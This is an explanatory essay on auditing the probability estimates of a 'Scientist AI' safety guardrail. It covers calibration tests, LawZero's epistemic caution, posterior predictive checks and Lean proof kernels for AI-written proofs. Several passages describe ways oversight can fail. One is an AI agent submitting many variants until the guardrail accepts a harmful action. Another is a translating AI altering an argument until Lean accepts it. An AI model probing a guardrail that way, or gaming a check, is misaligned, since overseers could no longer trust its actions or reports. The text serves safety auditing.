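Suppose that the network mentions tap water in 60% of the notes it generates under the water theory and 30% of those under the food theory. When it scores a note that mentions tap water, it gives the water theory a posterior of 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30), or 0.67. This is correct for the simulated notes, because two-thirds of those that mention tap water come from the water theory. But if real patients mention tap water 45% of the time whatever made them ill, the phrase is not evidence for either theory, and the correct posterior is 0.50. Tests on simulated outbreaks would not reveal this error, however many were run. The slanted scorer in the last section would also pass these tests, as long as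 the same slanted distribution supplied both the theories and the notes.

A failure would still show that the scorer is unreliable. A network's scores may be inconsistent with the theories it writes. If a scorer gives a 0.9 probability that the water caused each of a set of outbreaks, but its own simulator made the water the cause of only 60% of them, the scorer is wrong regardless of the data from real patients. The test would also show how well an inference machine has learned to use its world model to infer causes from effects.

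The test is much stronger when the simulator is independent of the network. For the earlier valve theory, for example, an engineer can write a program that simulates where patients live. Under that theory, all five patients live on the valve's 30 streets, while under the vaguer theory of contamination somewhere in the town, they are spread over all 120. The two theories have equal priors in this example. The network cannot do the hydraulic calculation and gives both the same likelihood, so its posterior for the valve is always 0.50.

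The network appears perfectly calibrated because it returns the prior, and half of the simulated outbreaks do come from the valve. Splitting the outbreaks by where the patients live reveals the network's error. When all five patients live on the valve's streets, the valve is the cause in 99.9% of cases, and otherwise it never is. As with the normal distributions, the auditor has to choose a feature of the data that bears on the theory, which here requires some knowledge of the pipes.

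### Checking forecasts against what happened

An auditor who wants evidence about the world needs *resolved questions*, whose answers are now known. The health officer could ask the system about earlier outbreaks in which a laboratory established the cause, or ask about next week's cases and wait a week. The answers must not be in the training data, because otherwise the network could repeat them without being able to predict.

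An uninformative system can pass a calibration test on resolved questions, just as it can pass SBC. Suppose that 10% of households in affected towns have a case. A system that gives every household a probability of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't show where to send help. Another system that gives 0.34 to a quarter of the households and 0.02 to the rest is also calibrated. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.090 for the first system and 0.071 for the second. Auditors should therefore report a score of this kind alongside calibration.

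Checking forecasts against known outcomes can expose errors that nobody would find by reading. In Murphy's forecasting test, the outcomes of 80 questions showed that the model's log ratios were too large by a factor of almost three or more, although some of the excess may have come from search results that repeated one another.

The number of resolved questions limits how much an auditor can learn. If 100 resolved questions each received a probability of 0.70, chance can move the share that come true by 9 percentage points either way. Low probabilities take more cases to check. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate of harm is below 1%, an auditor needs about 300 actions, none of them harmful, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

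Resolved questions are also a biased sample. Most concern ordinary events that happen soon, whereas a guardrail has to assess unprecedented actions whose harm might take years to appear. The Predictor also has to estimate some probabilities whose correct values nobody will ever observe, such as the probability of the first case note under the water theory. Poor calibration on sports results and elections would be a bad sign, but good calibration on them is little evidence of good calibration in these other cases.

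### Ten bad answers in ten thousand

Even a large and representative set of questions can hide the faults that matter most. Suppose that a guardrail evaluates 10,000 proposed actions. For ten critical ones the correct probability of harm is 0.92, but the guardrail gives 0.02. Each of these answers is wrong by 0.9, and together they raise the average error by

10 × 0.9 / 10,000 = 0.0009

If the average error on the other answers is 0.0200, the total is about 0.0209, and no one would notice the difference.

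A calibration check is hardly better at finding the ten bad answers. If 2,000 actions, including the ten, were each given a 0.02 probability of causing harm, the auditor would expect 40 of them to do so. The actual number would be around 49, which is within the range of 28 to 52 that chance alone would normally produce. Checking answers at random is not much use either, because a sample of 300 would miss all ten bad answers 74% of the time.

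The auditor can improve the odds of finding errors by checking where they would do the most harm. If all ten errors are among 200 proposals to change how the waterworks operates, a random check of 60 of those proposals would miss them all only about 3% of the time. This takes a fifth of the effort, but it requires someone to have thought of checking the waterworks.

A guardrail's rare errors may become more frequent when another AI is searching for actions that the guardrail will accept. If the guardrail wrongly accepts one harmful proposal in 1,000 and an agent submits 1,000 variants, the probability that at least one gets through is 63%, assuming the errors are independent. A test on ordinary proposals would measure the 0.1% failure rate but not the risk from repeated attempts.

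### What LawZero means by epistemic caution

LawZero's safety case requires the Predictor to avoid unjustified confidence. Bengio and colleagues call this *epistemic caution* and define it with a number ρ between 0 and 1. Let Q be the Predictor's probability for a statement and P the exact Bayesian posterior, given all the training data. The Predictor fails on a question if

Q < ρ/2 while P > ρ

or if

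Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P < 1 − ρ

With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if it assigns a harm a probability below 5% when the posterior is above 10%, or above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. It is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of the questions it receives in use on which it fails approaches zero as training continues. After finite training, developers can set a limit ε on that share.

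The ten bad answers are failures by this definition, since 0.02 is below 0.05 and 0.92 is above 0.1. But they make up only 0.1% of the questions, so the guardrail would satisfy the definition with ε = 0.001. The definition counts failures regardless of how much harm each would do.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the Predictor will be cautious in this sense by assuming that its answers converge to the posterior on nearly all questions asked in use. Every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2 between Q and P, so if gaps that large become rare, failures must too. The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption, which auditors would have to test. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that after any finite training the Predictor may be overconfident on some rare questions. They compare these cases to established scientific theories that fail when experiments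 reach untested conditions, and suggest that safety-critical uses may call for wider confidence intervals.

The Predictor is also judged against the posterior, not the truth. If the training data make a false theory look probable, a Predictor that confidently repeats the error still counts as cautious. Checking its answers against resolved questions can reveal such an error, but not whether it came from the data or the network.

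### Confidence intervals around a probability

The 2025 plan was to put a confidence interval around each probability and have the guardrail use a stricter threshold when the interval is wide. Bengio and colleagues call the uncertainty this interval represents "computational uncertainty", because more computation would reduce it even without new data.

The 2026 paper gives a rule for using such intervals. Suppose the Predictor's answer is within δ of the posterior for all but a fraction β of questions. To be confident that the posterior is below a limit, the guardrail should accept only answers below that limit minus δ. With a limit of 0.05 and δ = 0.02, it would accept an action only if the Predictor gave a probability of harm below 0.03.

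The ten critical actions would pass because their stated probability is 0.02. They belong to the share β that the rule's guarantee does not cover. Widening the interval for every question would not help much, because δ would have to exceed 0.03 to block these ten, and the guardrail would then also reject the other 1,990 actions with a probability of 0.02. An interval is useful only if it is wide for the questions the network gets wrong and narrow for the rest.

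Bengio and colleagues leave the measurement of δ to future work. They note that a claim such as "the posterior probability of harm is below 0.05" is a definite mathematical statement, so the Predictor can estimate how likely it is to be true. This would give a separate estimate of reliability for each question, but from the same network. If the network underestimates the probability of harm from a change at the waterworks, it could easily underestimate its own error as well.

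Auditors can test the intervals on small artificial problems where a program can calculate the posterior exactly, like the cases with duplicated reports that Shao and colleagues used. They can count how often the interval contains the exact answer, separately for easy, hard and deliberately misleading cases. This would catch intervals that are too narrow in general, but it would not establish δ for a real outbreak, which has far more unstated facts than any problem a program can solve exactly. Proving a bound on one particular answer would avoid relying on averages, but this is possible only where someone can state the problem precisely enough for a proof.

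## Comparing the model's predictions with the data

An auditor has to compare the theories with the observed data to find out whether every theory on the list is wrong about the real outbreak, because tests on simulated outbreaks cannot reveal this. In a *posterior predictive check*, the auditor uses the system's theories to generate artificial datasets, then looks for ways in which the real data differ from them. The check requires only samples, so the auditor doesn't need the network's likelihoods or access to its internal workings.

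### How the check works

The auditor:

1. draws a theory from the posterior, with values for any unknown quantities in it, such as an infection rate,
2. simulates a *replicated* dataset from that theory, as large as the real one,
3. computes a *test statistic*, a number that summarises some feature of the data, such as the largest count,
4. repeats these steps, say, 1,000 times and finds where the real data's statistic falls among the replicated ones.

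Let y be the real data, y′ a replicated dataset, T the statistic, and θ a theory with its values filled in. The *posterior predictive p-value* is

p = P(T(y′) ≥ T(y) | y) = ∫ P(T(y′) ≥ T(y) | θ) P(θ | y) dθ

The auditor estimates the predictive p-value as the share of replicated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real dataset's. A value near 0 or 1 means that the theories hardly ever produce data that resemble the real data on that statistic. The p-value is not the probability that the theories are true.

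Guttman introduced the idea in 1967, and Rubin (1984) formally defined it in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*. Rubin argued that Bayesians need to calculate frequencies, such as how often a model would produce data like those observed, as well as specify a model. Many applied statisticians had thought that a Bayesian should put all the effort into specifying one model, from which every conclusion would follow automatically.

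*Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) extended the method to statistics that depend on θ as well as the data, such as the total squared distance between the counts and what θ predicts. The motivating case was a brain scan with 22,464 counts. The measure of misfit was about 30,000, and a correct model would almost never give a value above 23,000, so the model was clearly wrong. But if a better model had reduced the misfit to 22,000 or 20,000, no standard formula could have established whether that was good enough. For any model that can generate data, simulation provides the values to compare it with.

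### Fifty streets and a missing theory

Suppose the outbreak grows until 200 people are ill on fifty streets of equal size, all on the contaminated main. The number of cases per street has a mean of 4 and a variance of 12. In the simplest version of the water theory, every resident has the same small chance of falling ill, independently of the others. The counts then follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.

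A natural test statistic is therefore the variance divided by the mean. In replicated datasets it is close to 1, with a standard deviation of about

√(2/49) = 0.20

The observed ratio is 3, ten standard deviations above the model's prediction. Under the model, the probability of a ratio that large is less than one in a billion, so the auditor would not expect any of 1,000 replicated datasets to have one.

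This rejects the Poisson version of the theory, whatever score the network gave it. The network's estimate of the infection rate hardly matters either, because under a Poisson distribution the ratio should be close to 1 whether the average street has two cases or ten.

If the food theory on the list also treats illnesses as independent, it fails too. The officer then knows that no theory on the list is adequate, which could not be learned from the posterior weights. The excess variance also suggests that the missing theory may involve contagion, because an illness that passes from person to person would produce many cases on some streets and none on others.

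The auditor should check each theory separately as well as the whole mixture. Suppose that the water theory has a weight of 0.71 and never reproduces the observed ratio, while a version of the food theory with a weight of 0.29 produces one at least as high half the time. The overall p-value is

0.71 × 0 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.145

This would pass at the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the theory with most of the weight cannot explain the data.

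### Using the data twice

If the auditor had chosen the mean as the test statistic, the Poisson theory would have passed easily. The system infers the rate from the real counts, so the replicated counts also average about 4, and the p-value is about 0.5. The check would use the same data to fit the theory and to test it.

Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) give a more extreme example in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*. They fit a normal distribution with an unknown mean to data from a Cauchy distribution, which produces outliers so large that the average never converges. With the mean as the statistic, the p-value approaches 0.5 as the data accumulate, just as it does when the data are normal.

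The same problem is milder in less extreme cases. If a model is correct, a calibrated p-value falls below 0.05 in 5% of datasets. Meng proved in 1994 that posterior predictive p-values vary less than calibrated ones, so they tend to stay near 0.5. Bayarri and Berger warned in 2000 that double use of the data "can induce unnatural behavior" (quoted in *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order*, 2014).

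The normal example from the last section, with a prior of N(0, 1) and a single reading y from N(θ, 1), shows the size of the effect. Given y, a replicated reading follows N(y/2, 3/2), which is centred halfway between the prior mean and y. With the reading itself as the statistic, p falls below 0.05 only if y exceeds 4.03. When the model is correct, this happens 0.2% of the time instead of 5%. If the instrument reads 2 units too high, the check detects the fault only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for a test whose false-alarm rate is actually 5%.

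According to *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023), defenders of the method reply that the p-value needs no such standard because it has a direct meaning, as the probability that a repeat of the experiment would give a statistic at least as large. That is a good answer for a statistician looking for ways to improve a model, but an auditor deciding when to raise an alarm still needs to know how often there will be false alarms and missed faults.

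One remedy is to recalibrate the p-value by comparing it with the p-values of many simulated datasets. This would fix the threshold in the one-reading example, but it cannot help when the p-value contains no information about the fault. Moran and colleagues showed that two such methods fail to distinguish Cauchy data from normal data.

They recommend withholding part of the data instead. The system fits its theories to one part, y_obs, and the auditor compares the replicated datasets with the other, y_new:

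p = P(T(y′) ≥ T(y_new) | y_obs, y_new)

For a broad class of statistics, they proved that this p-value has the correct false-alarm rate in large samples. In the Cauchy example, the probability of detecting the fault approaches 1. In another test, they fitted a regression with 100 coefficients to 50 data points. When the prior let the coefficients grow too large, the model overfitted. The held-out check and a check against the prior's own predictions rejected it, but the ordinary check and both recalibrated versions did not.

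The held-out check replaced an earlier version, the population predictive check, which had the wrong false-alarm rate. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) independently proposed the same held-out check.

Withholding data makes a test less sensitive. A variance-to-mean ratio of 1.5 would be 2.5 standard deviations too high for all fifty streets, but only 1.7 too high for 25 held-out streets. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) examines an alternative that compares each data point with a prediction based on all the others. The officer needs neither remedy, because the ratio is almost unrelated to the rate that the system fits, so the ordinary p-value is already close to correct.

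For the Scientist AI, the auditor would have to hide the held-out data from every part of the system. If the Predictor trained on all fifty counts, or the Explainer had access to them before it wrote its theories, 25 counts set aside afterwards would not be new to the system.

### Language models that propose the statistics

Choosing the variance-to-mean ratio takes some statistical knowledge, and a system may produce more theories than statisticians can examine. In *CriticAL*, Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write test statistics as short Python functions. They gave it a description of the dataset and the program that expressed a theory, but not the data. Ordinary code then ran the functions on the real and replicated data and calculated the p-values.

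Testing many statistics makes false alarms more likely. With 24 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71%. CriticAL therefore uses a *Bonferroni correction*, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With 24 tests, a raw p-value must be below about 0.002 to count as significant, so the auditor needs at least 480 replicated datasets to measure one that small.

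In experiments with artificial faults, such as a Poisson model of overdispersed counts, CriticAL's false-alarm rate closely followed the chosen threshold. At every false-alarm rate, it detected more faults than a fixed pair of statistics, the mean and the variance. Li and colleagues also used artificial radon measurements to compare it with a language model that criticised a theory without a significance test. The theory wrongly ignored the floor on which each measurement was taken. Of CriticAL's 20 critiques, five were significant, and four of those identified this omission. The other model's critiques often led to revisions that added irrelevant variables, such as soil type.

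Later systems have adopted the method of *CriticAL* (2024). *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Psych, which develops theories of human judgement and tests them on people online. In each round, a critic proposes eight statistics, and other agents revise the theories in response to any with a p-value below 0.05. If the eight tests were independent and uncorrected, at least one would raise a false alarm in 34% of rounds. False alarms do little harm in Auto-Psych, because a new theory is kept only if it also predicts well. An auditor who reported every alarm as a fault would need a stricter threshold.

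Auto-Psych found theories that predicted people's answers better than leading theories from the literature in all three areas it studied. But its best theory of which coin-flip sequences look random has 17 parameters for the whole group, and the earlier theories in the comparison have at most seven. Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that such theories may predict well without giving psychologists a satisfying explanation.

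*Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest detection rates. The researchers tested 200 programs that ran without errors but made a wrong statistical assumption, along with correct versions. Their predictive check used fixed statistics, mainly the mean, standard deviation, maximum and number of zeros.

| Check | Faulty programs detected | Correct programs flagged |
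|---|---|---|
| Unit tests (does the program run and return numbers?) | 0% | 0% |
| Rank tests on simulated data | 5% | 5% |
| Posterior predictive check | 56% | 0% |
| Accuracy on held-out data, compared with a correct program | 59% | 0% |
| Predictive check, held-out accuracy and tests of the fitting algorithm | 88% | 2% |

The rank tests did no better than chance because they never use the real data. The 88% is an upper bound because it assumes the auditor already has a correct program, and such an auditor would have little need for the audit. Without a correct program, the combined checks detected 62% of the faults, and adding a comparison of each program with a small library of standard models raised this to 78%.

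Predictive checks also helped language models correct their mistakes. Seven capable models repaired 84% of their faulty programs after receiving the results of the checks, 71% after another language model reviewed the code, 46% without any specific feedback, and 36% after being told that all the unit tests had passed. The drop from 46% to 36% suggests that telling a model it has passed uninformative tests can make it less likely to look for faults.

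Language models are less dependable when they have to run the whole analysis. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) found that current agents did not reason reliably about statistics when they had to choose a test, compute a p-value and draw a conclusion, although training improved them. For an audit, it seems best to let a model suggest statistics and to compute the p-values with ordinary code.

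### A wrong theory or a wrong inference

A check can fail because the inference is wrong, even when the theory is right. Suppose the Poisson theory is correct and the real counts average 4, but the network wrongly infers a rate of about 6. The replicated means then centre on 6, and the real mean is about 4.5 standard deviations below that, so an officer who looked only at the p-value might discard a true theory.

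Xu and colleagues encountered this problem with some complex models. The fitting algorithm failed even on the correct program, so the checks flagged that program too. The researchers left these models out of their main results and warn that including them would raise the false-alarm rate. The ambiguity matters even more for a Scientist AI, because its networks only ever approximate the posterior.

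The officer can often tell whether the theory or an inferred parameter is wrong by checking another statistic. In this example, the variance-to-mean ratio would pass, because it should be near 1 whatever the rate is, so the inferred rate is probably wrong. For an important theory, an engineer could also repeat the inference with a slower, more accurate method. If the original check still fails, the theory is probably wrong.

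### Theories that predict the same data

After the Poisson theory fails, the officer considers two replacements. In the first, the water caused the illness but some streets received a larger dose, so the expected number of cases varies between streets, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.8. In the second, the illness is infectious. An average of 2.2 people on each street catch it elsewhere, and each of them starts a cluster with an average of 1.8 cases, including their own.

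With suitable distributions for the doses and the cluster sizes, both theories lead to the same *negative binomial* distribution, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 12. The probability of each possible count on a street is therefore the same under both theories, so both pass the check, and no statistic based on the counts can distinguish them. But the water company would have to flush the pipes if one theory were true, and doctors would have to isolate patients if the other were. To tell which is true, the officer needs different data, such as the dates when members of the same household fell ill.

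Xu and colleagues describe the same limitation for theories that have different causal structures but make identical predictions. Theories that fit the existing data equally well may also make different predictions about new situations. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026) points out that when such equations diverge sharply outside the range of the data, at most one of them can be right there. A guardrail that assesses an unprecedented action has to make predictions outside that range.

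### Choosing a statistic that matters

The test statistic should reflect how people will use the prediction. A hospital preparing for the worst-affected street cares about the largest count. For fifty streets, the Poisson theory gives a 4% chance that at least one will have 12 or more cases, while the negative binomial distribution gives 86%. Both give the same expected total, so someone ordering medicine for the whole town might not mind the error.

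Standard statistics can miss important patterns. If all the badly affected streets lie at one end of the main, their location is strong evidence of where the contamination entered. But a check that uses only the mean, standard deviation, maximum and number of zeros could not detect this pattern, because shuffling the counts among the streets would leave all four unchanged. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the full set of checks caught one type of fault only 26% of the time because the faulty program still reproduced most of the measured features.

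*Model Criticism via Stochastic Optimization* (2026) proposes a held-out check that doesn't require choosing a statistic. The check finds outcomes that occur more or less often in the new data than the fitted model predicts. This can reveal unexpected faults, but an auditor still has to judge whether a discrepancy matters. Auditors who choose their own statistics should do so before looking at the data, or test them on fresh data, because almost any dataset has some feature that looks surprising in hindsight.

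### Simulating data from a sentence

All these checks need someone or something to simulate data from the theory. A theory stated in words, such as "The water supply caused the outbreak", does not specify how many cases to expect on each street. If the network that scores the theory also simulates the data, the audit is not independent of that network. The simulated case notes in the last section had the same problem.

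Suppose the network incorrectly models water from a single contaminated main as making cases cluster by street. When the auditor uses it to simulate fifty streets under the water theory, the simulated counts have a variance-to-mean ratio near 3, and the real counts pass the check. The same error had already given the real counts a high likelihood.

In *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024) developed a check in which a language model both replaces the theory and provides the scores. The model reads some real examples of a task and generates many more, which together take the place of an explicit theory. It then generates replicated data, and the check uses the model's own probabilities to measure how surprising these are compared with held-out real examples. Under certain conditions, the result approaches the ordinary posterior predictive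 p-value as the number of generated examples grows. The check can help a user decide whether a model suits a task, such as judging whether two medical questions mean the same thing. But it tests the model's unstated assumptions rather than a theory that a person could read.

Many language models are also poor at random sampling. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it chose A in all 200 attempts. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 78% of the time. It was much better at describing a distribution than drawing from it, with an average error of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 to 0.52 for the sampling methods. GPT-4o is an old model, but *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026)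 reports similar failures. When 11 models had to simulate people's heights one at a time, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the results had standard deviations of only about 1 to 6 cm.

A correct theory can fail if the replicated data vary too little. If a model simulated exactly four cases on almost every street, real Poisson counts would look far too variable by comparison. To fix this, engineers could have the network output a probability for each outcome and then draw the samples with an ordinary random-number generator. This would be easy with the Scientist AI's Predictor, which already returns probabilities. It would correct the sampling, but the probabilities would still come from the network under audit.

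### When code makes the check independent

Compiling a theory to code removes this dependence if the program generates the data. The auditor can then run the simulation as many times as necessary without the scorer, and anyone else can repeat it. In Auto-Psych, for example, an agent writes a theory in words and translates it into a program that predicts people's choices, and the critic compares the simulated choices with real ones.

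The translation can still be wrong. When Xu and colleagues had nine language models write statistical programs from plain descriptions, 15–47% of the programs that ran made unsuitable assumptions, depending on the model. The water theory does not specify a probability distribution, so the translator has to choose one, such as the Poisson. If the program fails the check, that choice may be wrong and the theory may still be true. A translator that sees the data first may choose assumptions that fit the data but do not follow from the theory. The auditor should therefore withhold the data from the translator, read the program, and ideally have someone else translate the same theory separately.

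The data must also be in a form that a program can produce. The fifty street counts are, but the three free-text case notes are not. Officials could turn the notes into a table with columns such as "drinks tap water" and "shops at the market", and a program could then simulate the same table under each theory. The check would remain independent of the scorer if the officials made the table without knowing which theory the system favoured. The check would not cover anything in the notes that the table leaves out.

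## Small trusted checkers for untrusted reasoning

Once a theory is a program, anyone can rerun it without trusting the network that wrote it. Mathematicians have long treated proofs in a similar way. A person, a search program or a neural network may write the proof, and a small program then checks every step. The check applies to that particular proof, whereas a calibration test shows only how often a system is right on average.

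### The de Bruijn criterion

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed an early system of this kind, Automath, around 1967. The *aut 4.1 manual* explains that people write proofs in Automath in enough detail for a computer to check them. The computer doesn't have to find the proofs. *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* calls such programs "justification systems" and warns against confusing proof checking with theorem proving.

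The principle behind Automath became known as the *de Bruijn criterion*. People can trust a proof from any source if a program small enough for them to inspect verifies it. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (Barendregt and Wiedijk, 2005) points out that a proof may take up several megabytes, but the verifying program only has to confirm that "the small number of logical rules are always observed". *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* (Barendregt, 2007) explains why the program must be simple. Engineers use tools to verify complex products, then have to verify those tools, and so on until they reach a tool simple enough to check by hand.

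The de Bruijn criterion requires the system to store the whole proof. Machine Logic's *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) compares it with the LCF approach, in which the programming language prevents any code outside a small core from creating a theorem. The LCF approach saves a lot of memory because it doesn't need to store the proof. A stored proof is more convenient for an outside auditor, who can check it later without rerunning the software that found it.

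### How a kernel checks a proof

Lean is a widely used *proof assistant*, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Its *kernel* is the part that checks them. In Lean, every statement is a *type*, and a proof of that statement is a *term*, or expression, of that type. A proof of "if A then B", written A → B, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

Let A be "the pump failed" and B be "the tap water was contaminated". The theorem is that if A implies B, and A is true, then B is true. In Lean's notation this is (A → B) → A → B, and a proof is the term

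fun h₁ h₂ => h₁ h₂

which takes two inputs and applies the first to the second. The kernel checks it as follows:

1. It assumes that h₁ has type A → B and h₂ has type A.
2. In the expression h₁ h₂, it looks up the type of h₁. This is A → B, so h₁ is a function that needs a proof of A.
3. It looks up the type of h₂, which is A, and confirms that this is what h₁ needs.
4. It gives h₁ h₂ the type B.
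5. It puts the two assumptions back in front, which gives the whole term the type (A → B) → A → B, and compares this with the theorem.

If the proof were h₂ h₁ instead, the kernel would reject it at step 2, because a proof of A need not be a function. The kernel can also calculate, so it checks 5 = 2 + 3 by reducing both sides to the same number. A proof of a famous theorem is an enormous term, but the kernel applies the same kinds of rules to each part of it.

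A critic of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis objected that a kernel confirms only that the pieces of a proof fit together, not that its reasoning is valid. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) replies that for a formal proof these are the same thing. That is right, but only for what the theorem asserts. The theorem about the pump would be valid even if there were no pump, so it doesn't establish that the pump failed.

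### Certificates for very large searches

A *certificate* does the same job for other computations. It is a record that lets a simple program verify an answer without trusting whatever produced it. *Satisfiability solvers*, for example, are programs that look for values of yes-or-no variables that meet every condition in a list. If a solver finds such values, they are the certificate, because anyone can substitute them into the conditions. If none exist, the solver needs to supply a proof of that.

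Take four conditions on two valves, A and B:

1. A is open or B is open.
2. A is open or B is closed.
3. A is closed or B is open.
4. A is closed or B is closed.

The first line of the certificate is "A is open". To check it, a program assumes that A is closed. Condition 1 then requires B to be open and condition 2 requires B to be closed, so A must be open. The second line is "contradiction". With A open, condition 3 requires B to be open and condition 4 requires B to be closed, so no setting of the valves satisfies all the conditions. At each line the checker only follows forced consequences, regardless of how sophisticated the solver was.

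In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a solver to prove that however the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 are coloured with two colours, some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, will be all one colour. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, far too much for anyone to read. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later verified all of it with a small checker that they had proved correct in the proof assistant Coq. No small program can check the scores of the Scientist AI's theories in this way, although anyone can read the theories themselves.

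### Proofs written by AI

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the Lean version, which OpenAI prepared for a tool called Comparator.

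Comparator checks a proposed Lean proof against a theorem statement that the user has already written in a trusted file, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. It builds the proof inside a sandbox, so that malicious code cannot interfere with the check, and exports the result. It then replays the exported proof with Lean's kernel, an independent checker, or both, and confirms that the proof establishes the trusted statement. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends Comparator for them.

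The trusted file for the matrix theorem is short. It defines an algorithm as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each as one operation, and requires every output to match the matrix product exactly. The written theorem also allows division. Maier notes that this makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that algorithms over infinite fields do not need division. The formal proof does not cover the written paper's minimum number of operations for each matrix size.

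*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), from the small auditing website Go Check Yourself, had rebuilt the proof's 257,771 lines of Lean code by 5 December. Lean's own checker and an independent one called nanoda both accepted the proof. The auditors didn't need to know how the AI found it or whether the AI had been right about anything else.

The matrix proof belongs to a collection of several hundred papers that OpenAI began releasing in the autumn. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, reports that a sign error led OpenAI to retract three of these papers, none of which came with Lean code.

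### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its authors intended. Xena gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that produces a different but true statement is harder to notice.

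Of 290 results in OpenAI's collection that come with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem from 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that the check covered the main theorem.

Contradictory assumptions can also make a theorem empty, because anything follows from a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. Its translation back into English seemed faithful, but a review of the proof showed that the assumptions contradicted one another. The researchers now replace the conclusion with an arbitrary unknown statement and check whether the same proof still works. If it does, the proof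 never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict one another. This test is much like replacing a written theory with a rival to see whether the answer changes.

Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. According to the Xena blog, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most complicated groups.

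A formal proof may also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a difference in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. They argue that checking a translated proof may give no confidence in the original, because the translating AI can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. People can still check one short theorem by reading it, and a valid Lean proof of the right theorem establishes it even if the written argument is wrong. But a reader who wants to know why the theorem is true might learn the wrong reason. An explanation from the Scientist AI carries a similar risk if the network reached its answer some other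 way.

### Axioms and assumed results

A proof also depends on its starting assumptions. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, normally at most three standard ones. Any gap the author has left in the proof appears on the list as an extra axiom. Few auditors will worry about the consistency of Lean's logic itself. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) recounts earlier work by Werner and Carneiro showing that this logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory is consistent together with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", a kind of very large infinite number.

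Results taken from other papers are a more practical risk. The Lean proof in *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) at first assumed several published results in geometry. The researchers then had an AI agent based on GPT-6 Astra spend several hours trying to derive something absurdly strong or to find a counterexample to one of the assumptions. It did not derive the stronger theorem, but it found that two of the sources contained wrong claims. In one case the researchers had correctly formalised a published statement that was false, and in the other their formal version didn't match the source. They then replaced the assumptions one by one with Lean proofs.

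### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that when the kernel processed certain nested definitions, it dropped some of the parameters before checking their types. A proof could therefore contain an invalid expression in one of those parameters and then derive a contradiction. Three days after publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

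The false proof also passed nanoda, because the copy used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that its developer had since fixed. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. Lawrence Paulson, who wrote it, knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed different bugs in two programs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. An OpenAI researcher then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught them all. This considerably weakens Paulson's objection, although the bugs were found by a deliberate search and not through false theorems that someone had published.

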